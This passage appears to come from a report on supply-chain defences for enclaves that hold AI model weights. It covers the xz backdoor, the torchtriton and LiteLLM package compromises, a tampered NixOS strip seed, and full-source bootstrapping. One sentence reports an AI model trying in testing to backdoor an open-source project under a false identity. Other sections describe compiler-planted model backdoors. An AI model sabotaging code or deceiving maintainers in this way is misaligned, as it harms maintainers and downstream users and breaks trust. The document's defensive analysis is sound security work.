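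A simpler check would be to compare the source files without building them. But Malka doubts this would work, because archives often differ from repositories for good reasons. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards the extra files as a feature, since they save users from installing more tools. Dietrich found that 23 of 28 Java packages included at least one source file missing from the repository. In XZ Utils, the malicious file was among several legitimate build files that also appeared only in the archive. Comparing binaries filters out most of these differences because few of them affect the binary.

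Neither comparison helps if the malicious code is in the repository, since both builds will then include it. In late February 2024 Jia Tan also added a stray full stop to a build file in the repository, which disabled support for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits the damage a hijacked program can do. The purpose of the change is unclear, but it would have passed Malka's test.

Malka would build from the repository rather than from release archives wherever possible. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends and found only 10 that used the repository's automatic archive. They could not establish where the code for another 9 came from. The PostgreSQL project keeps its release archives but has made them reproducible, so anyone can generate the archive from the repository and check that it matches. That check would have exposed the altered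 build file directly, under any build settings, but each project has to make its own archives reproducible.

### The same update in an enclave image

Suppose that an AI developer's loader image includes liblzma, perhaps because it came with the base system. An attack like the one on XZ Utils could get through as follows:

1. A patient outsider, now a trusted maintainer, publishes a release archive with a tainted build file and signs it with the usual key.
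2. An automated tool proposes the update. Two engineers see a new version number, a new hash and a valid signature, and approve it as source code.
3. Two separate teams build the image. Both download the same archive, whose hash matches the one that the engineers approved, so both produce the same infected binary.
4. The teams' hashes agree, so the developer approves the image's measurement and the key service releases the key.

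The xz backdoor targeted SSH servers, so it would probably have done nothing in a well-designed loader, which has no reason to run one. It would not even have been in the image if the team had compiled liblzma itself, outside a Debian or RPM package build. But the way it reached OpenSSH should worry an AI developer. Reviewing OpenSSH's source would not have revealed the connection to liblzma, which came from a distribution's patch and another library. A loader that holds the weights key is exposed in the same way to every library loaded into its process.

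Four controls could have interrupted the attack:

| Control | Effect on the xz attack | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the dependency | The image contains no liblzma to infect | An infected xz on the build machine |
| Building from the repository | The trigger is missing, so the payload does nothing | Malicious code committed to the repository |
| Delaying updates | A wait of five weeks would have lasted until Freund's disclosure | A backdoor that stays secret for longer |
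| Reviewing binary files | The two test files hold up the update until someone explains them | Malicious code in readable source |

Removing the dependency is the most reliable of these because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic already recommend starting from an empty base image. Since the attack, systemd's developers have been cutting its dependencies, and OpenSSH's developers have looked for ways to make the distributions' patch unnecessary. But an AI developer can't remove everything. A loader running in a virtual machine needs a kernel, and Linux itself contains code for unpacking xz files. On 20 March 2024 Collin, apparently in good faith, proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of that code. Where a library has to stay, Lins and colleagues suggest running it in a separate process with few permissions. A compromised decompressor would then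 not share memory with the key, but someone has to design the separation for each program, and it slows the program down.

Building from the repository would have been enough in this case, and some projects switched to it within days, including Arch on 28 March and the Haiku operating system on 30 March. This practice would not stop a maintainer willing to commit the trigger openly. But that maintainer would take a bigger risk, because everyone who follows the project can see a change to the build instructions, and the commit records who made it.

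Waiting 30 days before adopting new releases might not have kept the backdoor out. Version 5.6.0 had been public for 34 days when Freund published his findings, so a team with that rule could have adopted it on 25 March, four days before he published. RAND's 24-hour wait, which applies to changes in the weight-handling interface, would have made no difference. Waiting also works only if somebody else runs the new version and looks closely at it, as Freund did, partly by luck. Delays also hold back security fixes, so a team needs a faster route for urgent updates. An attacker who controls a project could try to abuse that route by describing a tainted release as a fix.

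Reading binary files is of little use, so reviewers need to ask where each one came from. Lins and colleagues recommend storing the commands that generate test files instead of the files themselves. XZ Utils moved in this direction with version 5.6.2, which dropped two old tests whose compiled input files were hard to reproduce and explained how to recreate some others, according to NewReleases' *github tukaani-project/xz v5.6.2*. A builder can also delete a dependency's test files before compiling it. With xz, this would have removed the malicious script that the trigger was meant to run.

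Reviewers can also examine the compiled library. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which AI models summarised the differences between liblzma 5.4.7 and the backdoored 5.6.0, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly identified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini missed the backdoor when using its own summaries but detected it when using GPT-5's. This is encouraging for teams that receive precompiled dependencies, and newer models should do better. But it is a single case, and the attack was already so well known that the models' training data may have included accounts of it.

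None of these controls prevents someone like Jia Tan from becoming a maintainer. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could verify people's legal identity before promoting them, as Debian's developers do by meeting in person and signing one another's keys. They acknowledge that attackers can steal or borrow identities, and that some volunteers have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also want companies to pay maintainers, which would give them more time for review and make them harder to bribe. An AI developer could pay the maintainers of the few projects that remain in its loader, and funding a second reviewer there would probably help more than adding another signature check.

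Infiltration may also become much faster. Jia Tan spent almost two and a half years on XZ Utils. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours during testing trying to put a backdoor in a real open-source project, and used a false identity to vouch for itself.

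## The torchtriton incident and the packages inside an AI inference image

Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years before adding the backdoor. In December 2022, somebody got malicious code onto the machines of people using PyTorch, the framework in which developers write and run most large models. This took far less effort, because the attacker only had to register the unclaimed package name of one of PyTorch's own components, torchtriton. An image that serves a model contains dozens of such packages, and many arrive already compiled.

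### A public package with an internal name

PyTorch publishes daily test builds, called nightlies, on its own package index. In late 2022 the Linux nightlies depended on torchtriton, PyTorch's build of a GPU compiler called Triton. PyTorch hosted torchtriton on its own index but had not registered the name on PyPI, the main public index. An outsider registered it and uploaded a copy with malicious code added. When users installed a nightly with pip, Python's standard installer, pip chose the copy on PyPI because, according to PyTorch's notice, PyPI takes precedence. Security researchers call this dependency confusion.

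Anyone who installed a Linux nightly build of PyTorch with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received the fake torchtriton package. PyTorch learned of it on the afternoon of the 30th. Its notice gives no download count, but the news site BleepingComputer reported more than 2,300 downloads. PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package.

The malicious program ran when code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It also read the user's SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, skipping files of 99,999 bytes or more. That limit would have excluded a large model's weights but not the 32-byte key that decrypts them. The program sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that translate domain names into network addresses,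 which many firewalls let through.

According to Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, the uploader claimed they had no malicious intent and had deleted the data. PyTorch withdrew the affected nightlies, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder on PyPI under the new name. The placeholder protects only that name, so an AI developer with its own internal packages has to register one for each of them or prevent its build machines from consulting the public index.

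### Two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call more than 100 AI services through one interface. Organisations also run it as a gateway, which stores their keys for those services. Attackers published malicious versions in March 2026 and again in October, both times to steal credentials.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal LiteLLM's PyPI publishing credentials. They uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the official build, and the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's repository.

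A bug in the malware led to its discovery. An engineer at FutureSearch was using a code editor with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM but did not specify a version, so the editor fetched the newest one, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier. The bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop, according to FutureSearch's timeline, and the engineer investigated.

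LiteLLM says that the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer period fits the downloads better, because at PyPI's estimate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would account for only 68,000, even if every one had fetched a bad version. PyPI calculated that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because it specified the versions of its dependencies.

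LiteLLM then tightened its release process. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary by a Korean PyTorch community, it moved releases to a separate repository, signed its container images and adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts short-lived credentials from an approved pipeline instead of a permanent token. These measures would have made the March attack much harder. In October the attacker took over the approved pipeline instead. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the company's account:

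1. On 27 May a configuration file went into a public repository by mistake. It contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. LiteLLM soon removed the file but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. With it, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers.
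3. The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to disable the protections.
4. On 21 October the attacker started a release as one engineer and approved it as the other.

LiteLLM normally required the final approval to come from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to get releases out faster. An attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, as Wang admits, though this would have left more obvious traces.

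RAND asks for two people to approve changes to sensitive code. LiteLLM's system checked for approval from two accounts, but one attacker controlled both. An AI developer could require each approver to use a hardware key, but this achieves little if an attacker with an administrator's stolen token can switch the requirement off. The service that releases the decryption key for the model weights should therefore check the approvals itself, under rules that the repository's administrators cannot change.

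The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes and on Docker Hub for about two and a half hours. The security company Upwind reported it first. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures cited by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, although automated systems account for some of these downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Microsoft found that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, so an unused package in an image is still a risk.

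The official pipeline built and signed the October release, so its signature was valid, as SolarWinds' had been. But comparing the package with the repository exposed the malware. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the published source package matched a public commit except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added the malware, which was in no public commit, so building LiteLLM from the public repository would have produced a clean copy.

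The maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, had a similar problem in April. Their advisory, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (OSV, 2026), reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to harvest credentials. As of the advisory's last update on 12 May, they did not know how the attackers had got in.

### What an inference image contains

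A well-designed loader would probably include neither LiteLLM nor PyTorch Lightning, since a gateway can run outside the enclave and a loader does no training. But it needs most of the following:

| Component | Examples | Usual form | Can the developer rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language runtime | Python | Compiled program | Yes |
| Framework | PyTorch | Python code with compiled libraries | Yes, apart from the NVIDIA libraries it uses |
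| Serving engine, which schedules users' requests | vLLM, SGLang | Python code with compiled GPU routines | Mostly |
| GPU libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | NVIDIA's binaries | No |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA's Linux driver | Part source, part binary | Only the part that runs in the kernel |
| Supporting packages | Tokenisers, web servers | Mixed | Usually |

Developers could compile PyTorch from source, but they install it prebuilt because compiling takes a long time. They have to install cuBLAS and cuDNN prebuilt because NVIDIA does not publish the source. Each library is hundreds of megabytes, so examining the binary thoroughly is impractical for most teams.

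*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that precompiled binaries for AI hardware "may contain compromised code". It recommends pinning every dependency to a specific version with a verified hash and scanning it for vulnerabilities. If an intruder had altered a file before NVIDIA published it, checking the hash would not detect the change.

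An AI developer that uses NVIDIA's confidential computing already depends on the company for the chip and its attestation. Using NVIDIA's libraries as well gives attackers another way in, because an intruder who reached the servers that build cuDNN would not need to compromise the chip's design or signing keys.

These libraries must handle the decrypted weights but do not need the key, so the separation that Lins and colleagues suggest for xz would help here too. One process could obtain the key, decrypt the weights and pass them to the serving engine in a second process. A subverted library in the serving engine's process would then have to exfiltrate the weights themselves, not just the key.

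### Deep-learning compilers as a second toolchain

The package that torchtriton imitated was a compiler. Deep-learning compilers such as Triton, TVM and XLA translate a model's operations into code for a particular chip. They are a second toolchain alongside gcc and the linker, so checking gcc does not cover them.

Some packages in an inference image compile code while the model is being served. PyTorch, for example, can use Triton to generate GPU code after the program has started. The enclave's measurement then covers the compiler but not the code it generates. If the loader reads previously compiled code from a cache outside the enclave, the measurement covers neither that code nor the tool that made it. Developers can instead compile in advance and include the results in the image, but those results are hard to reproduce. Some compilers time several versions of a routine and keep the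 fastest, which can differ between runs.

*ImpNet* (Tim Clifford, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed, using image and language models, that a deep-learning compiler can add a backdoor to a model. The altered compiler inserts operations into the compiled model that check the input for an exact pattern very unlikely to occur by chance. If they find the pattern, they override the model's answer, and otherwise the model behaves as before. Inspecting the training data or weights doesn't reveal the backdoor, since neither has changed, and tests of the finished model are unlikely to include the pattern. The researchers concluded that the backdoor can be reliably detected only at the stage where it is inserted, so developers need to know the origin of their compiler as well as their data.

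ImpNet needs a malicious compiler, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Simin Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works with an ordinary one. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. The researchers built models in which these rounding differences made a trigger work only after compilation. In tests on six models, three unmodified commercial compilers and two kinds of hardware, the trigger always worked and accuracy on normal inputs did not fall. They also examined 100 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and, in 31 of them, found inputs that gave different results after compilation, even though nobody had planted a trigger.

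Both attacks change a model's answers without leaking its weights, so they matter here mainly because they show how little anyone checks this toolchain. In the second, the attacker supplies the model, which is an unlikely route against a developer serving weights it trained itself. A deep-learning compiler is more useful to a thief as an ordinary dependency, because its code runs inside the serving process and could read whatever that process can. The fake torchtriton's code ran this way whenever a program imported it. An AI developer can rebuild an open-source compiler such as Triton from reviewed source, using a conventional compiler that has passed Wheeler's test, and then treat it like any other part of the image.

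### Which defences would have worked

Four common precautions would have dealt with these incidents to different degrees.

| Defence | torchtriton, December 2022 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hashes | Effective if the team had recorded the genuine file's hash | Effective for teams that kept an earlier version | Effective, unless the team followed a moving label such as "latest" |
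| Private package mirror | Effective if pip could reach only the mirror | Effective if the mirror delayed new releases | Effective if the mirror delayed new releases |
| Minimal image | No help to a loader that needs Triton | Effective for a loader that does without LiteLLM | Effective for a loader that does without LiteLLM |
| Build without network access | Effective only if the earlier download was safe | Effective only if the earlier download was safe | Effective only if the earlier download was safe |

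A team can pin its dependencies with a lock file that lists the exact version and hash of each package, and the installer rejects anything else. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` records version numbers without hashes. Pinning version numbers alone would have been enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks, since the malware came in new versions, but it doesn't protect against a different file with the same name and version number. Container images should also be pinned by hash. PyTorchKR notes that in October the labels `latest` and `main-stable` both pointed to the infected image for a time. A team that named its image by hash would have continued to get the old one.

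A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. It would have stopped the fake torchtriton only if the build machines had no other package source. Adding a private index while keeping the public one recreates the setup that exposed PyTorch's nightly builds to dependency confusion. A mirror that fetches each new release from PyPI on request would have passed on the malicious LiteLLM versions.

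A delay fixes the second weakness. PyPI recommends that installers ignore very recent packages and gives three days as an example. That delay would easily have blocked both LiteLLM attacks. It might not have blocked torchtriton, which people could have been installing for five days before PyTorch found out, and the xz backdoor lasted more than a month. Credential thieves tend to act quickly and conspicuously, but someone trying to steal a model's weights has good reason to wait.

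**Minimal images.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise leaving out whatever the loader doesn't need. Doing so would have been the surest protection against both LiteLLM attacks and the xz backdoor. A team has to check indirect dependencies too. FutureSearch's engineer never chose to install LiteLLM, which came with a plugin the company had mostly stopped using. Compiling the model's GPU code in advance could let a loader leave out Triton as well.

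**Builds without network access** have two steps. The first downloads the listed files and checks their hashes, and the second builds the image offline, so the build cannot pick up a new version halfway through. The isolation also protects the build machine. According to PyPI, the malware in LiteLLM's March release ran on installation, so it could have stolen passwords and signing keys from an ordinary build server. On an isolated machine, it could not have sent them anywhere. But if the first step downloaded a bad package, the second would build it into the image, and the package would later run in an enclave that can communicate with the outside.

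The same isolation might have prevented the March attack at its source. A scanner needs access to the code, but not to the credentials used to publish it. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment without those credentials, the compromised scanner could not have stolen them from there.

### Why pinning preserves a bad version

A lock file records whichever file the team accepted, good or bad. If an engineer had created one on 28 December 2022 with the fake torchtriton installed, it would have contained the fake's hash. Every later build would have required the fake and rejected the genuine file as a mismatch. Rebuilding would not have revealed the problem, because every team would have used the same lock file.

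Quarantining a package on PyPI does not remove it from private mirrors. A build that fetches the file from PyPI would fail once it had gone, and somebody would find out why, but a build that uses a mirror would keep working. In this respect the mirror makes the pin more dangerous, and the team has to watch for security advisories and act on them. Advisories can be slow to spread. PyTorch Lightning's maintainers published theirs on 30 April 2026, but the entry that OSV reproduces from the Python community's advisory database is dated 29 June.

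An approved measurement is also a pin, because the key policy accepts the image until someone removes the measurement. A developer that discovers a bad package in its loader therefore has to correct the lock file, delete the package from the mirror, build a new image and withdraw the old measurement. If the old image received the weights key, the developer should assume that the key has leaked and re-encrypt the weights with a new one. Re-encryption protects only the copies the developer still controls, because a thief who took the old encrypted file and also has the old key can still decrypt it.

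## A tampered utility that spread through NixOS, and building from a readable seed

A lock file fixes which packages go into an image, but the builder also needs tools to build them. The compiler was built with an older compiler and the linker with an older linker, back to a set of ready-made binaries, called the bootstrap seed, that the builder took on trust. Linux distributions pin the seed by hash, but few people examine it. In July 2026 Malka and colleagues reported that they had altered one program in the NixOS seed and infected nearly every program in a complete installer, while all the source code stayed clean.

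### How one copy of strip infected its successors

The seed contained about twenty programs, including a C compiler and basic commands such as tar and gzip. The researchers chose strip, which removes symbols from finished programs to save space. Symbols, such as the names of functions, help with debugging, but a program doesn't need them to run. NixOS runs strip by default at the end of every package build, so strip rewrites almost every program in the distribution.

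Malka and colleagues added code to the seed's copy of strip and started an ordinary build:

1. The seed's compiler compiled a new strip from the official source. At this point the new copy was clean.
2. At the end of that build, the old strip processed the new one, as it would any other program. It removed the symbols and added its own extra code.
3. NixOS later built strip again with a newer compiler, and the infected copy from step 2 infected this one too.
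4. The last copy joined the standard environment, the set of tools with which NixOS builds all its packages, and infected those packages.

Thompson's compiler had to recognise its own source, so an edit to that source could stop the backdoor from spreading. The altered strip does not read source code. It also works on programs in any compiled language, whereas a C compiler can tamper only with C programs. The infected programs included some written in Rust and Go, as well as the Python interpreter and sudo, which lets a user run commands with an administrator's rights.

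The researchers tested the attack on NixOS's graphical installer, which contains 3,799 programs that a user can start. Every package built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs that run from a command line, 3,790 displayed the researchers' message, "You've been pwned!" Firefox was the exception because its build recipe turns strip off.

They then ran NixOS's functional tests for the installer, which start the whole system in a virtual machine and carry out tasks such as using graphical applications and installing NixOS from scratch. None of the tests failed. Nothing broke during the builds partly because infected programs did not display the message while a build was running, although the infected strip still infected other programs. A real attacker would take the same precaution, so this doesn't make the result less realistic.

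### Which other tools could do the same

Three conditions allowed strip to spread the infection:

- The builders trust a copy of the tool before they have built it from source, because it comes with the seed.
- That copy modifies the newly built copy.
- The new copy then does the same job in later builds.

Malka and colleagues checked close to forty programs that NixOS's standard build procedure calls by name.

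| Tool | Normal job | Could it infect its own successor in the course of that job? |
|---|---|---|
| strip | Removes symbols from finished programs | Yes, as the experiment showed |
| patchelf | Changes where a finished program looks for its libraries | Yes, it meets all three conditions |
| install, cp | Copy finished programs into place | Plausibly, depending on how each package installs itself |
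| make | Runs the build commands | No |
| sed, patch | Edit source text | No |
| tar, gzip, xz | Unpack archives | No |

The last three rows are less reassuring than they seem because they describe what the genuine tools do to finished programs, and a tampered tool could do something else. SUNSPOT had no legitimate function in SolarWinds' build. An AI developer should therefore assume that any program in the seed could alter the result, and shouldn't concentrate its checks on strip and patchelf.

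Turning off strip, as Firefox's recipe does, would have kept this infection out of a loader. But patchelf, the compiler and the linker would still run.

### What the experiment leaves open

The prototype works only on ordinary PC processors and doesn't infect shared libraries, so it would have missed the ones that make up much of PyTorch. It did infect the Python interpreter that loads those libraries, and an infected interpreter in the process that holds the weights key would be enough for a leak.

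The researchers made the infection easy to find. It signals its presence, labels its own code, and identifies strip by its file name. They also let it spread to everything to see how far it would go. They point out that a real attacker could let it pass only from one copy of strip to the next until it reached its target, perhaps years later. Most programs on the system would then be clean, and inspecting a sample of them would probably reveal nothing.

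Other distributions build their first tools differently, and some may not run strip by default, so the result does not directly apply to them. But the researchers expect the same pattern to work wherever an old copy of a tool modifies its replacement.

The experiment also assumes that an attacker has already replaced a program in the seed, which is probably the hardest step. Malka and colleagues suggest that an attacker might break into the system that produces or publishes the seed, or get a tampered version accepted as an authorised update. NixOS's update procedure, *Bootstrap files*, requires that the binaries come from the project's own build service, and one named person uploads them.

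Reviewers may not check an update to the seed closely. *Bootstrap-files updates amplifiy exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, a post on the NixOS forum, warned that a tampered seed could get in through what looked like a routine refresh. The post describes an update that the project had already merged without the instructions that had let reviewers repeat earlier ones. A new seed comes from building NixOS with the old one. A reviewer who repeats that build will get a different result if the attacker has altered only the new seed, but the results will match if the old seed was already infected.

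### Why rebuilding doesn't reveal it

The same difficulty defeats reproducible builds in general. Anyone who rebuilds a NixOS package starts from the pinned seed, so a tampered strip adds the same code every time and all the hashes match. The source, recipe and dependency list are all genuine.

Examining the finished system doesn't point to the seed either. According to comments in its source code, NixOS is meant to have a final standard environment that neither contains the seed's files nor refers to them. In the experiment, the final environment had no references to the seed, but its strip utility was still infected. A security team that lists every component of an enclave image would not find the seed, because the image no longer needs it.

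### Whether double-compiling would reveal it

Malka and colleagues argue that Wheeler's diverse double-compiling would also miss the attack. The test adds a second compiler, but if both sides of the comparison use the same tampered `strip`, it alters both outputs in the same way and they still match.

That fairly describes the test in its narrow form. Wheeler ran his GCC test on a single Fedora system without checking its assembler, so a tampered assembler could have altered both results in the same way.

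Wheeler's dissertation names assemblers, linkers and loaders as good places for an attacker to hide a trigger. His remedy is to count shared tools as part of the compiler, and this can extend to all the software on the machine. He left the supporting programs out of the GCC test to keep a first experiment manageable, and he expected that adding them would only take more work.

The wider test for strip would run on a machine that doesn't use NixOS. Testers would build the source of NixOS's compiler, assembler, linker and strip with an independent compiler and an independent version of strip, such as the one from the LLVM project. They would then use the resulting tools to build the same source again and compare the output with NixOS's binaries. Neither build would use the tampered strip, so the output would lack its extra code and differ from NixOS's binaries.

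Malka and colleagues did not try this, and it would not be easy. NixOS names each package's folder after a hash of everything used to build it, including the seed, and programs record those folder names. A build from different tools would therefore differ from the original even without tampering. The testers would have to force the original names onto the second build, much as Wheeler had to reuse one folder name for GCC.

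In an email exchange in November 2009, the security researcher Gadi Evron told Wheeler that the problem has no end, since everyone eventually takes some component on blind faith. Wheeler agreed that people have to accept some components, but not that they do so blindly, because a second system has checked the first. He added that checking an entire operating system requires all its source code, another compiler that can compile it, and the time to make it work. Evron replied that the tester still trusts the second system. Both are right, but corrupting two unrelated systems in matching ways is much harder than corrupting a single seed.

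If an enclave team tests only its C compiler, the compiler could pass while the toolchain still contains a strip that infects the loader, so a report that a toolchain "passed" should list which programs the test covered.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

Double-compiling checks an existing toolchain. The alternative, called a full-source bootstrap, is to build a new one from a seed small enough for a person to read in full.

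Guix, a Linux distribution from the GNU project, was the first to do this. Its builds used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, which its manual describes as next to impossible to inspect. By 2020 Guix had cut this seed to about 60 MB. In 2023, Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the distribution's more than 22,000 packages were now built starting from a 357-byte program.

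The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores any comments, and writes out the bytes the digits represent. Its own source is a file of the same kind. One line contains the digits `58` and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments. A person can produce the exact binary by hand, without the usual compiler, by deleting the comments and converting the digits. For this reason, the manual's chapter, also called *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, treats the binary as source.

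Guix then builds each tool with the ones before it:

1. hex0 builds hex1, a slightly more capable version of itself, which leads to hex2. These add labels, so that a programmer can refer to a place in the code by name instead of counting bytes.
2. They lead to a simple assembler and then to a tiny C compiler.
3. With these, Guix builds M2-Planet, a compiler for a limited form of C.
4. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which has about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the language Scheme, and one of those programs is a fuller C compiler.
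5. Mes compiles a modified version of tcc, the small compiler that Wheeler used for his first test.
6. tcc makes it possible to build GCC 2.95.3, which dates from 2001, along with old versions of the C library and of binutils, the package that contains strip.
7. Further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, from which Guix builds the rest of the system.

Step 6 builds strip from source, like everything else. No older copy exists to infect it, so the first of the three conditions no longer holds.

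The chain has to start with such old software because newer versions need more tools to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8, released in 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. Guix asks the developers of GNU packages to take more responsibility for keeping their software buildable from simple tools. It also complained that some packages publish their source only as xz archives, which are hard to unpack early in the chain, and welcomed a promise that the text editor sed would offer gzip archives again.

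### How much of the chain people have read

A readable seed offers no protection until someone reads it. Helsing, a European defence company, read a 256-byte version of hex0, and its *Trusting trust* accounts for every byte. Headers that Linux needs to load the program take up 84 bytes, and the remaining 172 are code. The program makes five calls to the kernel, to open, read and write files and to exit. Helsing made 121 checks and found nothing unexpected.

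Helsing then examined the next few tools, up to the tiny C compiler, and compared the early ones with versions of the same programs in two other notations. It found small faults, none of which was a security hole. For example, the early assemblers don't check whether they managed to open a file, so a missing file makes the build fail without an error message. Finding such faults suggests that the review was thorough, although Helsing is judging its own work.

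The amount of code grows quickly after that. One person can review Mes, but GCC is too long for that. A full-source bootstrap removes backdoors that exist only in inherited binaries, as Thompson's did, but not backdoors in the source of tcc or GCC, or in the patches the chain depends on. Guix needed 31 patches for one version of tcc alone, and a patient outsider who wanted to plant a backdoor might prefer to contribute to a little-known project of this kind rather than to GCC. But the early sources are old and rarely change, so a review of them remains useful for years.

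### What stays trusted

The figure of 357 bytes leaves out several things that have to work honestly while the chain runs.

**The build driver** is the largest of them in Guix. It is a prebuilt copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, and it carries out the build instructions for the first packages. It takes up about 25 MB, some 70,000 times the size of the seed. It starts the programs that compile the early tools, so a tampered copy could interfere with their output. Guix acknowledged the problem in its announcement and was working to make Mes compatible enough with Guile to reduce the dependence.

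**The kernel** loads every program in the chain and handles every file. Guix listed the kernel as unfinished work in 2023. One possible solution is live-bootstrap, which builds a minimal Linux system from a seed that the computer can start directly, without an operating system. Wheeler mentions an older precedent, in which tcc's author showed how a computer could compile the Linux kernel each time it started, so it would not need to store a compiled one.

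**The processor and its firmware** run everything, and no amount of building from source can replace them.

Builders can reduce all three risks by running the chain on machines with different kernels and processors and comparing the final binaries. Reproducible builds are much more informative here than they were with a shared unreadable seed, because two teams that start from the same readable 357 bytes have no unreadable program in common except the ones they choose to share. Helsing recommends this kind of comparison for the parts it could not audit.

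In 2023, however, the chain worked only on ordinary PC processors, and the Guix manual still lists Arm as work in progress. An AI developer whose enclaves run on Arm servers therefore can't assume that the whole chain is available. Adding support for another type of processor takes a long time because old compilers may not support it. For example, GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, a newer type of processor, and the first GCC that does needs C++, so Guix's developers had to add RISC-V support to a much older version.

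### The change in NixOS

NixOS had begun to replace its seed before the strip experiment appeared. Nieuwenhuizen (2026) writes in *Please review the draft for January's report* that a full-source bootstrap became part of NixOS's standard environment on 28 January 2026. Nieuwenhuizen develops GNU Mes and wrote Guix's 2023 announcement.

Accounts differ on where the work came from. Nieuwenhuizen and Reproducible Builds credit Wire Jansen's bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Dortmund. A participant in Guix's IRC chat (*IRC channel logs*, 2026) treats the thesis and the change to NixOS as separate projects, and says the change had gone into "staging", a branch where NixOS collects changes before they reach its main version. All three agree that the new bootstrap starts from hex0.

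Jansen (2025) tackled the larger problem of building both the Nix package manager and NixOS from a seed that a person can audit. The slides *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* describe an outer stage that uses live-bootstrap to produce a small Linux system and then Nix, and an inner stage that uses that Nix to build NixOS. An earlier attempt to bring Guix's method to NixOS had been abandoned in 2023, though its code was still in the package collection.

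In a developers' chat on the day of the change (NixOS, 2026), one participant confirmed that the old seed files were gone and listed what still doesn't come from source: the hardware and firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that does Nix's job, and the hex0 seed. The participant thought live-bootstrap could handle the kernel and Nix.

The revision that Malka and colleagues tested still started from ready-made programs. On PC processors, the new bootstrap would remove the ready-made `strip` that their attack tampered with. An attacker could still target Nix itself. Helsing compiled its own copy of Nix from source, but with a compiler from an ordinary Linux distribution. It plans to rebuild Nix with the audited tools and compare the two copies, and it describes the problem as unresolved until then.

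Rust also remains outside the chain. In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* chat room (2026), a developer said that NixOS still relies on prebuilt binaries for Rust. An attacker who altered those binaries could infect later Rust compilers and, through them, a loader written in Rust, however small the rest of the seed was.

### Enclave systems built from source

The security company Distrust applies full-source bootstrapping to enclaves. It argues, much as Pattern Labs and Anthropic do, that the hash in an attestation is of little use to someone who cannot find out which source produced it. Its EnclaveOS is a small Linux-based operating system for enclaves. The developers build it with StageX, a distribution and toolchain they designed to be reproducible and bootstrapped from source.

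EnclaveOS includes as little as possible. The sensitive program runs in a virtual machine with no network hardware, and a second machine handles outside connections. The program that starts everything else is about 500 lines of Rust. StageX draws on Guix, live-bootstrap and mrustc, an independent Rust compiler written in C++. With mrustc, builders can compile Rust starting from a C++ compiler instead of accepting a prebuilt Rust binary.

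Distrust describes the state of the work as follows:

| Component | State |
|---|---|
| StageX | In use at a number of organisations; Distrust's staff are still the main contributors |
| EnclaveOS on Amazon's Nitro system | Working proof of concept, incomplete |
| EnclaveOS on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, or on a customer's own machines | Planned |
| Attestation through Intel TDX, AMD SEV or a separate security chip | Planned |
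| QuorumOS, from the company Turnkey, and Nautilus, from Mysten Labs | In production; both adapted EnclaveOS's approach |

Distrust says that the current version of EnclaveOS supports only Nitro, although other passages describe attestation from several vendors as if it already worked. It also says that several "high risk organizations" use that version. Its claims about adoption call for some caution because it has a commercial interest in EnclaveOS and a sister company is building a hosting service for it. The production systems are better evidence that companies can run enclaves built this way.

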